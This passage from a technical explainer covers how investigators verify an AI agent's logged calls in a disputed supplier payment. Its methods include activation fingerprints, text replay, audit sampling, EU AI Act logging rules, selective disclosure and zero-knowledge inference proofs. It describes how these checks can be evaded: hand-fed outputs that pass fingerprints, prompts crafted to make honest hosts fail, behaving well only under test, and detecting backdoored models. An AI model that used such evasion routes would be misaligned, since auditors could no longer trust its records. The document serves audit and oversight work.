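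The margin itself stands out, since only about one honest token in 100,000 had a margin above 4.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The investigator should therefore check the tokens for the payee, the amount and the account separately. When the location of a fault is unknown, Karvonen and colleagues suggest averaging only the most extreme margins. In one test, a simulated bug made the software choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ordinary average missed this bug, but the average of the extremes detected it with 10,000 tokens.

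### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

Before a model computes its scores, it turns each token into a list of numbers called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. Comparing activations reveals a wrong computation sooner than comparing text, because two models can pick the same token from very different activations. But the operator has to save some record of the activations during the original run.

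*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the 128 largest activations of the last layer, with their positions, once for the prompt and then every 32 output tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. It encodes the 128 points as a polynomial that passes through all of them, which takes 258 bytes instead of the 262 kilobytes needed for the full activations.

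The verifier runs the model over the whole text in one pass and compares the values. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. A fingerprint fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the average or median difference between the mantissas exceeds a set limit. Across several GPU types and attention kernels, the worst honest run had 28 differing exponents. When the verifier used a different model, at least 125 differed. Ong and colleagues set the thresholds after examining the errors in some of these experiments, but the gap between 28 and 125 is wide enough that the exact exponent threshold matters little for detecting a different model.

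Activation-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, instead uses a random matrix *P*, shared by both sides, to compress the full list of activations *a* into a much shorter fingerprint, *f* = *Pa*. The verifier computes its own fingerprint *f̂* and measures the distance ‖*f* − *f̂*‖. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so activations that were far apart stay far apart. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with an AUC above 0.999, and the fingerprints took up 25 to 75 per cent less space than TOPLOC's for the same accuracy.

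Neither fingerprint shows that the declared model wrote the text. The manufacturer could type a payment order by hand, feed it to the declared model as though the model had just written it, and save the activations from that pass. The investigator's pass would produce the same activations, so the check would succeed. Karvonen and colleagues call a successful check a proof of "reconstructability", meaning that the declared model can process this text and produce these values. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that a model that needs less compute could write the answer while the declared one only computes the fingerprints.

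Hashing the activations does not help. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) lets a customer check commitments to a model's activations without rerunning the model, but states that these checks "do not establish provenance". Token-DiFR comes closer, since a hand-typed order would rarely consist of the tokens that the seed selects. An operator should save both the fingerprints and the seed if it can, and use the fingerprints to test the computation and the seed to test the choice of tokens.

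### Comparing text when the weights are closed

For a closed model, the investigator has to compare a new answer with the recorded one as text. Zhou does this with CharMatch, the share of character positions at which two texts agree:

CharMatch = (positions with the same character) / (length of the longer text).

Suppose the recorded output is "Pay 4820 to José Vega".

| New output | Positions that agree | CharMatch |
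|---|---|---|
| "Pay €4820 to José Vega" | 4 of 22 | 0.18 |
| "Pay 9820 to José Vega" | 20 of 21 | 0.95 |

The first rerun gives the same instruction, but the added euro sign shifts every later character by one place, which lowers its score. The second scores far higher, although it orders a payment of more than twice the amount. Comparing the payee, amount and account as separate fields would avoid both errors, and an investigator should do that wherever the output has a fixed structure.

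Zhou tested nine models from seven providers at temperature 0, with 100 prompts covering six kinds of task and ten repetitions of each. That design needs 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400, so it is unclear how many runs each figure is based on. Across 15,120 comparisons, the average CharMatch was 0.538 between answers from the same model and 0.114 between answers from different models. The same-model averages ranged from 0.169 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-4.1 at 0.617. Kimi K2.5's answers were therefore not much more similar to each other than answers from different models were.

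Zhou proposes a threshold of 0.98 for code and 0.10 for prose, and says that the cross-model average of 0.114 lies well below even the lower one. It lies above it. With a threshold of 0.10, an average answer from the wrong model would pass, so for prose the test cannot establish which model ran. Zhou also estimates that at most about 2 per cent of cross-model pairs would pass any reasonable threshold. At 0.10, the highest average that estimate allows is

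0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.118,

which is only just above 0.114. Nearly every failing pair would have to score just under 0.10 and nearly every passing pair close to 1.

The best single threshold in Zhou's data is 0.146. Zhou chose it by Youden's *J*, the share of same-model pairs that pass minus the share of cross-model pairs that pass. At that threshold *J* is 0.572, so the two error rates total 43 per cent. If the test wrongly failed 20 per cent of honest reruns, it would wrongly pass about 23 per cent of answers from other models. Comparing the sets of words in the two answers does slightly better, with a *J* of 0.592. Zhou flags an answer if any of four similarity measures falls below its threshold, which catches more substitutions but fails more honest reruns.

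The same measure did well against deliberate tampering. Zhou trained hidden misbehaviour into three small open-weight models, and replay detected the altered versions at least 90 per cent of the time in each of 357 configurations. The altered models' ordinary answers had also changed, with an average CharMatch of 0.057 against the originals. However, Zhou's table gives no false positive rate, and an unaltered model whose output often differs between runs could fail the same test.

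For a closed model, the investigator should first send the disputed input 20 or 30 times to see how much the answers vary. A different amount in the record is strong evidence against a match if the payee and amount never change across these runs, but not if they change in a third of them.

### What a match says about the input

Many contexts can lead to the same output, so a successful replay is evidence about the input only to the extent that the output depends on it.

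The manufacturer says that the context contained a paragraph from the supplier about a new bank account. The supplier says it did not. The investigator can run the model over the recorded output twice, once with the paragraph (context *x*) and once without it (context *x*′), and compare the probability of the output *y* in each case:

*P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*y* | *x*′).

Each probability is the product of the individual token probabilities, which all come from a single pass. All the numbers in this table are invented.

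| Recorded output | Probability with the paragraph | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| **"Approved"** | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| **Payment order, in full** | 0.73 | 3 × 10<sup>−14</sup> |
| – decision to pay | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| – amount of €48,200 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| – new 12-digit account number | 0.96 | 10<sup>−12</sup> |
| – request for same-day payment | 0.80 | 0.05 |

If the agent answered only "Approved", the ratio is 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. An investigator who had thought both stories equally likely would then put the probability of the manufacturer's story at 51 per cent. The full payment order gives a ratio of about 26 trillion, almost all of it from the account number, which the model would have been very unlikely to produce by chance.

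That ratio compares only two contexts. If the model wrote the order, the ratio shows that the account number was somewhere in what the model read, but another email or a false database result with the same number would fit just as well. The investigator should therefore repeat the calculation for every rival explanation that somebody has put forward, and use the signatures to determine where the paragraph came from.

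The same method can give some evidence about an input missing from the record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model pays 3 per cent of the time when the context includes the supplier's warning and 90 per cent of the time when it does not. The agent paid, so the ratio is 30 to 1 in favour of the warning never having reached the model. But an agent that handles thousands of invoices will sometimes pay despite a warning, and those payments are likely to be investigated because they went wrong. A ratio of 30 is therefore enough reason to look for the missing record, but too weak to use in its place.

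If the seed was recorded, the investigator can also use it to run the input with and without the disputed paragraph. If both runs reproduce the recorded output, the investigator can't tell from the replay which version the agent read, and the paragraph may have been added later. This happens easily with long documents. If the agent read a nine-page invoice and used only the total on page one, a replay with page one alone may also reproduce the output.

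Fingerprints are more sensitive to changes in the input than the output text is, because the activations at each position depend on all the earlier tokens, including those that did not change the answer. Ong and colleagues tested this by adding one of three instructions to ordinary chat prompts.

| Added instruction | Fewest exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Recommend a vitamin supplement in answers about health | 95 |
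| Avoid statements and opinions on homelessness or poverty | 74 |
| "Always praise tacos." | 67 |

All three are far above the threshold of 38, so the check caught every altered prompt, even the three-word one. A fingerprint that the operator committed to during the call would be good evidence against a later claim that the system prompt had contained an extra rule. Whether the fingerprint would reveal one changed digit on page seven of an invoice is less clear. The added instructions could affect the model's whole answer, and Ong and colleagues expect minor changes to a prompt to be much harder to detect.

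### Working out the cause of a mismatch

A mismatch can have innocent causes, and most of them are easier to test for than a swapped model. The investigator can rule them out in this order.

1. **Wrong input or settings.** Rebuild the token sequence and compare its hash with the recorded one. Then check the temperature, the seed and the version of the chat template.
2. **Missing context.** Look at where the large margins occur. If they fall on facts that appear nowhere in the context, such as an order number, the model probably read something that the record lacks. Hidden reasoning and text added by the provider are also candidates.
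3. **Numerical noise.** Repeat the check on the operator's type of GPU with the same serving program, and compare the margins with those of honest runs. Noise mostly produces small margins between nearly tied tokens.
4. **Wrong model.** Run the likely substitutes, such as a compressed version, the previous release or a smaller model from the same family.

Karvonen and colleagues encountered the first cause in November 2025, when they sent 2,000 prompts to five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B and scored about half a million tokens from each. Groq's score was close to that of the uncompressed model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit compression it advertised. The other three scored worse. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template with an older system prompt. This probably explains much of the difference, and those hosts may have been running the right model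 on a slightly different input.

The earlier table for Llama 3.1 8B helps identify which setting is wrong. A wrong seed raises the average margin sharply but does not change cross-entropy, because the text is still typical of the model. A temperature that is too high raises cross-entropy and barely affects the margin. Compression raises both a little. A wrong document in the context could also raise both, so the investigator should confirm the input before testing other models.

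A close match from one of the substitutes is much better evidence of a swap than the declared model's failure alone. If none matches closely, the investigator has ruled out only the causes on the list. Somebody may have edited the output after the model wrote it, in which case one or two tokens usually have huge margins while the rest match.

The sender of an input could also cause a mismatch on purpose. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that amplify rounding errors enough to make an honest host fail the check. A supplier planning a dispute could hide such text in an invoice. Repeating the replay on the original type of hardware and software offers some protection, because the errors should largely recur there.

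### How many records to check

In a dispute over one payment, the investigator checks the calls behind that payment. An insurer or auditor may instead want to know whether an operator's records are reliable in general, and replaying all of them would cost too much. If a share *p* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

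1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of an operator that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records. If an auditor checks 3,200 records, the probability of missing all the false ones is 0.999<sup>3,200</sup> ≈ 0.04, so the auditor has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The total number of records makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample.

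The formula assumes that a check always recognises a false record and never flags an honest one. If a check recognises a false record only half the time, the probability of catching at least one falls from 96 to 80 per cent. False positives are the bigger problem. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, 3,200 checks would flag about 32 honest records along with about three false ones. A flag should therefore lead to a stricter second check, preferably an exact replay on the original type of hardware.

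Zhou turns the same formula around to ask how often a model could still deviate after passing every check. If it deviates on a share *ε* of prompts, it passes *n* independent checks with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Requiring this to be at least *α*, the risk of error that the auditor accepts, gives

*ε* ≤ 1 − *α*<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For *n* = 50 and *α* = 0.01, the limit is 1 − 0.01<sup>0.02</sup> = 0.088. Zhou's table gives 0.089. After 50 passes, the auditor can be 99 per cent confident that the model deviates on at most 8.8 per cent of prompts. After 500 passes, the limit is 0.9 per cent.

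"Deviate" here means only that CharMatch falls below the chosen threshold. With the prose threshold of 0.10, a model could satisfy the bound while writing something quite different every time. A strict threshold can fail an honest model, because the bound requires all *n* checks to pass. An honest model that passes each check 90 per cent of the time would pass all 50 only about once in 200 attempts. A model that misbehaves only when one particular supplier writes could also easily stay under the 8.8 per cent bound.

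Both formulas also depend on how the auditor chooses the records. Above all, the operator has to commit to every record before anyone knows which ones the auditor will check. An operator that learned the choice first could prepare honest records for those calls and falsify the rest. *Seal, Then Sample* follows this order. In one run, the system sealed all 163 chunks of a computation before it drew five for proof. A sample this small would rarely catch a single false chunk, since five random draws would include it only 3 per cent of the time.

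Neither side should be able to influence which records are checked. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses verifiable random functions, whose results nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards. It is designed for networks in which strangers run models for one another, and it also makes test requests look like ordinary ones so that a host can't behave well only when it is being tested. Two companies can more simply each commit to a secret random number, then reveal both numbers and use a hash of the two together to choose the records.

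The auditor also has to sample from a complete list, because a sample can't include a record the operator never made. If the operator fails to produce a chosen record, the auditor has to count that check as failed. Otherwise, the operator could hide false records by withholding them.

Operators choose which records to falsify. If the manufacturer has one false payment among a million records, 3,200 random checks have a 0.32 per cent chance of finding it. The auditor would do better to replay every payment above, say, €10,000 and randomly sample the rest.

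## When the content or the model is out of reach

An investigator can check only content that somebody still has and agrees to hand over. If the manufacturer has lost the system prompt behind the €48,200 payment, the prompt's hash is still in the log and the signature still verifies, but nobody can recover the text from the hash. The investigator can then establish only that the manufacturer committed to something on 3 March. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that an anchor doesn't make the content available, so the parties also need an agreement on who stores it and who may obtain it.

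### Who keeps the content, and for how long

The verifier can use any copy with the right hash, so one surviving copy of the supplier's invoice is enough, whichever company has it. The system prompt, the database results and the agent's notes exist only at the manufacturer, so they need a second copy elsewhere. The manufacturer could leave an encrypted copy with a storage company and the key with a law firm. Neither could read the content alone, and a contract could oblige them to decrypt it together if the manufacturer lost its copy or refused to produce it. The stored material should include the salts, the public keys and the chat template, because the verifier needs them too.

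*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* counts a claim as auditable only if the required records can be obtained from named writers. It adapts this requirement from ISAE 3000, an auditing standard under which auditors check whether they can obtain the evidence before accepting the work. Two companies can easily test whether they can get records from each other by each requesting ten at random every quarter.

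The content should be kept for at least as long as somebody can bring a claim over the payment, which is often several years. The storage needed is rarely a good reason not to keep text. At the sizes given earlier, an agent that does 1,000 runs a day, with 200 calls in each, would add less than a terabyte a year.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems. It defines the provider as whoever develops a system or puts it on the market under their own name, and the deployer as whoever uses it. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

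| Duty | Who has it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The system can record events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | The lifetime of the system |
| Keep the logs under its control (Articles 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer | As long as suits the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| Keep the technical documentation (Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system reaches the market |
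| Give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request (Article 21) | Provider | While it controls the logs |

Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum, and financial institutions keep their logs under their own sector's rules.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

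Even then, the Act would do little for the invoice dispute. An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk. If it were, Article 12 would require logging events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't mention hashes or the text the model read. It mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, and only the data that led to a match. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. If a payment was made on 3 March, the deployer could delete its log in early September, and the supplier might complain in October.

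Regulators have stronger powers than private parties. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's central AI regulator, the AI Office, can order an operator it supervises to retain all data needed to assess compliance. If the operator defies a formal information request, the Office can impose a penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. But the Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so the supplier could not count on the Office for evidence.

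### What a refusal may be taken to mean

Content may be missing because the manufacturer is hiding an embarrassing prompt, protecting a trade secret, following a deletion schedule or recovering from a failed disk, and the absence alone doesn't show which. If the claim depends on that content and no other record settles it, the verdict in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* is "undecidable", however well the parties specified the claim beforehand.

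A contract can handle a refusal by barring a party from relying on any claim about content that it had a duty to keep and can't produce within 14 days. A manufacturer that couldn't produce its system prompt could then no longer argue that the prompt had required human approval, but the supplier would still have to prove its own case. The two simplest rules would both invite abuse, because never counting missing content against a party would encourage it to discard or hide anything damaging, and treating missing content as proof of guilt would let the supplier win by demanding a document that it knew the manufacturer had lawfully deleted.

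The investigator can learn more by asking for other records from the same week. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest operators lose 2 per cent of their content, while dishonest ones withhold a damaging item half the time and lose the rest at the same rate. A damaging item is then about 25 times as likely to be missing if the operator is dishonest. If this operator has also lost a fifth of its other records, the assumed rate of ordinary loss rises to 20 per cent and the item is only three times as likely to be missing.

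Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold the content from the other side, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a neutral expert. If the manufacturer also refuses to let such an expert check the prompt, the need to protect trade secrets doesn't explain the refusal very well.

### Disclosing a few records at a time

Somebody who is investigating three events out of a thousand doesn't need to read the other 997. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore encrypt each event's content with its own key. A key derivation function (HKDF), which nobody can feasibly run backwards, produces the keys in two steps from one master secret:

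*K<sub>t</sub>* = HKDF(*master*, *t*), and

*k<sub>t,i</sub>* = HKDF(*K<sub>t</sub>*, *i*),

where *t* identifies an epoch, meaning a batch of events under one Merkle root, and *i* an event within it. The operator hands over *k<sub>t,i</sub>* for each disputed event. The investigator decrypts the content, compares its hash with the one in the record, and follows the Merkle path to the anchored root. The key of one event is no help in opening another. The records themselves do show tool names and times in plain text, so even an investigator without any keys can count how often the agent made payments.

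A court order for the wrong key could expose far more than the disputed records. The recipient of an epoch key can derive the key of every event in that epoch, which is 100 events in the main tests. The recipient of the master secret can read everything encrypted under it, including anything encrypted later. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme provides selective disclosure only when the operator cooperates. An operator that receives such an order should offer the event keys first, because they are enough to decrypt the disputed records. Changing the master secret every month would also limit how much one secret can expose.

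*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may go ahead. It stores messages, tool results and the users' secret signing keys, all encrypted under one master key. The signing keys are shared-secret keys, so anyone with the master key and the database could read the stored content and also forge messages in the users' names. An investigator should receive decrypted content from such a system, not the master key.

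An operator can also disclose only part of a certificate. In Zhou's enhanced design, the issuer signs the certificate with BBS+, a signature scheme that lets an agent prove its certificate is valid and meets some condition, such as listing an approved model, without showing the rest. The supplier could check this without learning which tools the manufacturer uses. The check takes 13.8 milliseconds, about 142 times as long as an ordinary certificate check. Somebody still needs the hidden details to run a replay.

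### Deleting content while keeping the hashes

Data protection law may require an operator to delete what a person wrote, but removing a log entry would break the hash chain. A common solution is crypto-erasure, in which the operator destroys the decryption key and leaves the encrypted text and hashes in place.

Kodathala uses the same term for a slightly different process, in which the gateway clears the encrypted text from entries older than the retention period, marks them as redacted and logs the redaction. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover a digest of the content and the decision, but not the encrypted text. However, the master key survives, so anyone who holds it can still read an old backup of the database. Destroying a key makes every copy unreadable, including forgotten ones, but Kodathala's gateway can't do that for one person because everybody's data depends on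 the same key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend destroying or re-encrypting the epoch key, because anyone who has it can derive a deleted event key again. But the master secret can regenerate the epoch key. To delete one event from an epoch of 100, the operator would therefore have to save the other 99 event keys and the keys of all other epochs, then destroy the epoch key and the master secret. Independent random keys would make deletion much simpler, but would require storing perhaps 32 bytes per event.

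Anyone can still recover a short entry from its unsalted hash by hashing guesses until one matches, although Kodathala describes cleared content as unrecoverable. The operator therefore has to salt the hashes from the start and destroy each salt along with its content. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether this kind of erasure satisfies the EU's data protection regulation, because that depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person.

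A call cannot be replayed once its records are deleted. An operator that learns of a dispute should suspend scheduled deletion of the relevant records, if the law allows it.

### Recovering a prompt from the model's hidden states

A server sometimes still holds the model's activations (hidden states) after the text is gone. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token, so that state identifies the whole prompt.

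In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the last hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. For standard models with smooth components, this function is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different last hidden states. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of producing a collision. The probability stays zero after training because ordinary training steps can't map a region with volume into a set with none. The theorem does not cover compressed weights or the rounding that real computers do. In experiments on six models, they also ran billions of comparisons and found no collisions.

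The SipIt algorithm recovers the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *c*, and the prompt is *ab*. SipIt computes the first hidden state for each of the three tokens and finds that only *a* matches the stored one. It then tries *aa*, *ab* and *ac*, and only *ab* matches the second stored state. The number of trials grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For 50,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the worst case is 6.4 billion trials, although SipIt can use gradients to try the most likely tokens first.

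SipIt needs the states at every position of one layer. Recovering the prompt from the last state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. Keeping the states as a backup would make no sense, because one layer's states for a 50,000-token context take up about 410 megabytes (4,096 two-byte numbers per token), compared with roughly 200 kilobytes for the text. SipIt is therefore useful only when states happen to survive, for instance in a copy of a server's cache made soon after the incident.

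If the states survive, the investigator can check the recovered text against the recorded hash, and a match establishes what the text was, whoever supplied the states. Without a recorded hash, the states are weaker evidence, because whoever holds them could have produced them afterwards by running the model on an invented prompt.

The same result means that a company that deletes its users' prompts but keeps the full hidden states has in effect kept the prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues mention that an attacker might obtain these states through leaked caches, shared servers or interfaces that expose internal values. The short activation fingerprints described earlier contain far less information, and SipIt in its current form does not work on them. But anyone with the model can test a guess by running it on a suspected document and comparing fingerprints, so an operator should keep fingerprints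 as confidential as the text.

### Letting somebody else run the check

If the content still exists but its owner won't show it to the other side, the two sides can appoint a replay facility like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose for data centre inspections. The manufacturer gives the facility the full context, and the model's provider gives it the weights. After the replay, the facility reports only the verdict and deletes everything. The computation costs a few cents, as calculated earlier, so most of the expense is for contracts and security. Both sides have to trust the facility to keep their secrets and report honestly. A large provider may well refuse to let its weights leave its premises, and the facility's staff would then have to work there.

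**Secure hardware** can replace some of that trust. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that the machine's owner can't normally inspect or alter. The chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chip's maker, producing a signed statement called an attestation. If the software adds hashes of its input and output to the attestation, a verifier can check which program processed which tokens without seeing the tokens. Zhou rates this as the strongest way to establish that the declared model ran, but notes that most hosted models don't currently run on such hardware. The attestation also has to come from the original run, so an operator can't add it after a dispute begins.

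An attested model can still receive a false input from an ordinary harness. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the gateway for tool calls in secure hardware too. A verifier could then check that the gateway matched a published version of the software, instead of trusting that the operator hadn't switched off its logging. A stolen attestation key or a route around the gateway would still defeat the check.

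**The provider's own copy** is the easiest alternative when the provider is not a suspect. A signed hash of the input and output tokens reveals nothing about long texts, but it can confirm a context that the manufacturer produces later. If the context is lost, a stored copy can replace it. *Hearsay* found in its comparison that such copies can be accurate, but an investigator has to request them before they expire.

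### Proving that two texts match

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, but it proves only that statement.

In Zhou's zero-knowledge variant of replay, someone reruns the model, and a proof then shows that the new output is similar enough to the recorded one, without disclosing either. The proof doesn't show that the declared model wrote the new output, so a manufacturer that did the rerun itself could submit the recorded text twice and get a perfect score. The proof is therefore useful only if someone trustworthy ran the model. It also uses CharMatch's thresholds, which let many answers from the wrong model pass when the text is prose.

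### Proving the whole inference

Proving that the model itself computed the answer is much harder, because the proof has to cover billions of multiplications. According to Zhou, such a proof takes about 120 seconds per interaction. An earlier system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Proofs have since become faster and cover larger models. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports these times on a single GPU:

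| Model | Tokens | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 398 seconds |

Sable turns each step of the model into equations between whole numbers. The prover commits to all the values, and the proof combines the equations into polynomials and tests them at random points. A polynomial of degree *d* that is not zero everywhere has at most *d* zeros, so a false equation passes each round with probability at most *d*/*q*, where *q*, the number of possible points, is about 2<sup>124</sup>. The arithmetic wraps around at a prime *p* of roughly 2<sup>31</sup>, which makes 5 and *p* + 5 equal, so Sable has to limit the size of every value to stop a false sum from passing that way.

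The proof covers every generated token, where the answer stopped, and the random choice of tokens. The seed for that choice comes partly from a random value supplied by the client, so the provider can't choose a convenient seed. A 4,096-token proof for Qwen2.5-32B costs 6.4 cents and is 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds without the weights.

The purchasing agent's call, at 51,000 tokens, is three times as long as anything Solberg tested. Judging by the published times, it would take about 40 minutes and cost under two dollars, if the hardware could handle it. The cost is small in a dispute over €48,200, but 40 minutes is far too long to spend on every call.

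Sable proves the output of a special whole-number version of the model, so a provider has to serve that version from the start and can't use Sable to prove an ordinary run after the fact. In one test, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original Qwen2.5-32B's at only 86.3 per cent of positions. For the two Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. The whole-number version always gives the same result for the same input and seed, so a provider that had served it could wait for a dispute and prove only the disputed calls.

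Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. The verifier needs the prompt and the answer, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a closed model. The system is therefore meant for open-weight models and for auditors.

FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable, hides the model's weights. It covers Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token. When it handles 24 windows of 1,024 tokens at once on one GPU, it proves about 111 tokens a second, or one window every nine seconds on average. Each proof is about 19 megabytes. By default, it proves only the most likely next token after the window. An optional mode checks every token of an answer by a looser standard. Neither mode covers random sampling or shows that an answer is complete.

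To keep the input secret as well, a proof would also have to cover the hash computation, showing that the hidden input matches the hash in the signed record. Solberg built a circuit for the hash function BLAKE3 that takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte block, so a 200-kilobyte context would add only around ten milliseconds. To use this circuit, the signed record would have to use BLAKE3 too, but many current designs use SHA-256.

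### Sampling the computation instead

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only small random parts of the computation. They describe a model as a network of neurons. The value of neuron *j* is

*a<sub>j</sub>* = *φ*(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>ij</sub>* *a<sub>i</sub>*),

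where the sum runs over the neurons that feed into it, *w<sub>ij</sub>* are the weights and *φ* is a fixed function. The check works as follows:

1. The provider commits to all the neuron values in a Merkle tree.
2. The verifier picks a random output neuron, and the provider opens its value and the values that feed into it.
3. The verifier checks the formula using the weights of the declared model.
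4. The verifier picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated neurons would work less well than checking a full path, because the differences between models in the experiments appeared mostly in the late layers. A random neuron from an early layer would usually pass the check even if the model were different. A full path also ends at the input, which the provider can't change.

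This method gives a weaker guarantee. It aims to detect a model that behaves substantially differently from the declared one. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, it caught every such substitution, and several natural ways of forging the values also failed. But this evidence is experimental, and a clever forger might succeed. The method is better suited to auditing many calls than to settling a dispute over one digit in one payment order. It also reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

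Anchuri and colleagues offer another protocol for when two servers have run the same input and disagree. A referee asks both for their intermediate results halfway through, then keeps halving the stretch in which they first diverge. With a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds to find the first disputed step, which the referee can compute alone. The protocol works if at least one server is honest. Honest servers must get identical numbers, so it needs the same exact arithmetic as exact replay.

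### Comparing the options

For the invoice dispute, a neutral replay facility is the most practical choice if nobody prepared in advance. Secure hardware and full proofs require less trust in people, but they could be used for that payment only if the operator or provider had adopted them before 3 March.

| Option | What it reveals | Who or what the verifier must trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral replay facility | Input and weights to the facility, the verdict to everyone else | The facility | Cents of computation, plus contracts and security |
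| Secure hardware | Hashes of the software, input and output | The chip's maker and the machine's physical security | Suitable hardware, in place before the run |
| Provider's signed hash | Almost nothing about long texts | The provider | Very little, if the provider offers it |
| Provider's stored copy | The whole request | The provider | Very little, but the copy may expire |
| Zhou's text comparison | Whether the two outputs are similar enough | Whoever reran the model | One replay and a small proof |
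| Two servers and a referee | Input and weights to both servers, one step to the referee | At least one of the two servers | Two exact runs |
| Sampled computation | Some weights and internal values | Experiments showing that forgeries fail | Milliseconds of proving per call |
| Full proof with Sable | Prompt, answer and a little about the weights | The cryptography and the published commitment to the weights | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model |
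| Full proof with FlashProve | Nothing about the weights | The cryptography and the published commitment to the weights | About nine seconds per 1,024-token window, in batches |
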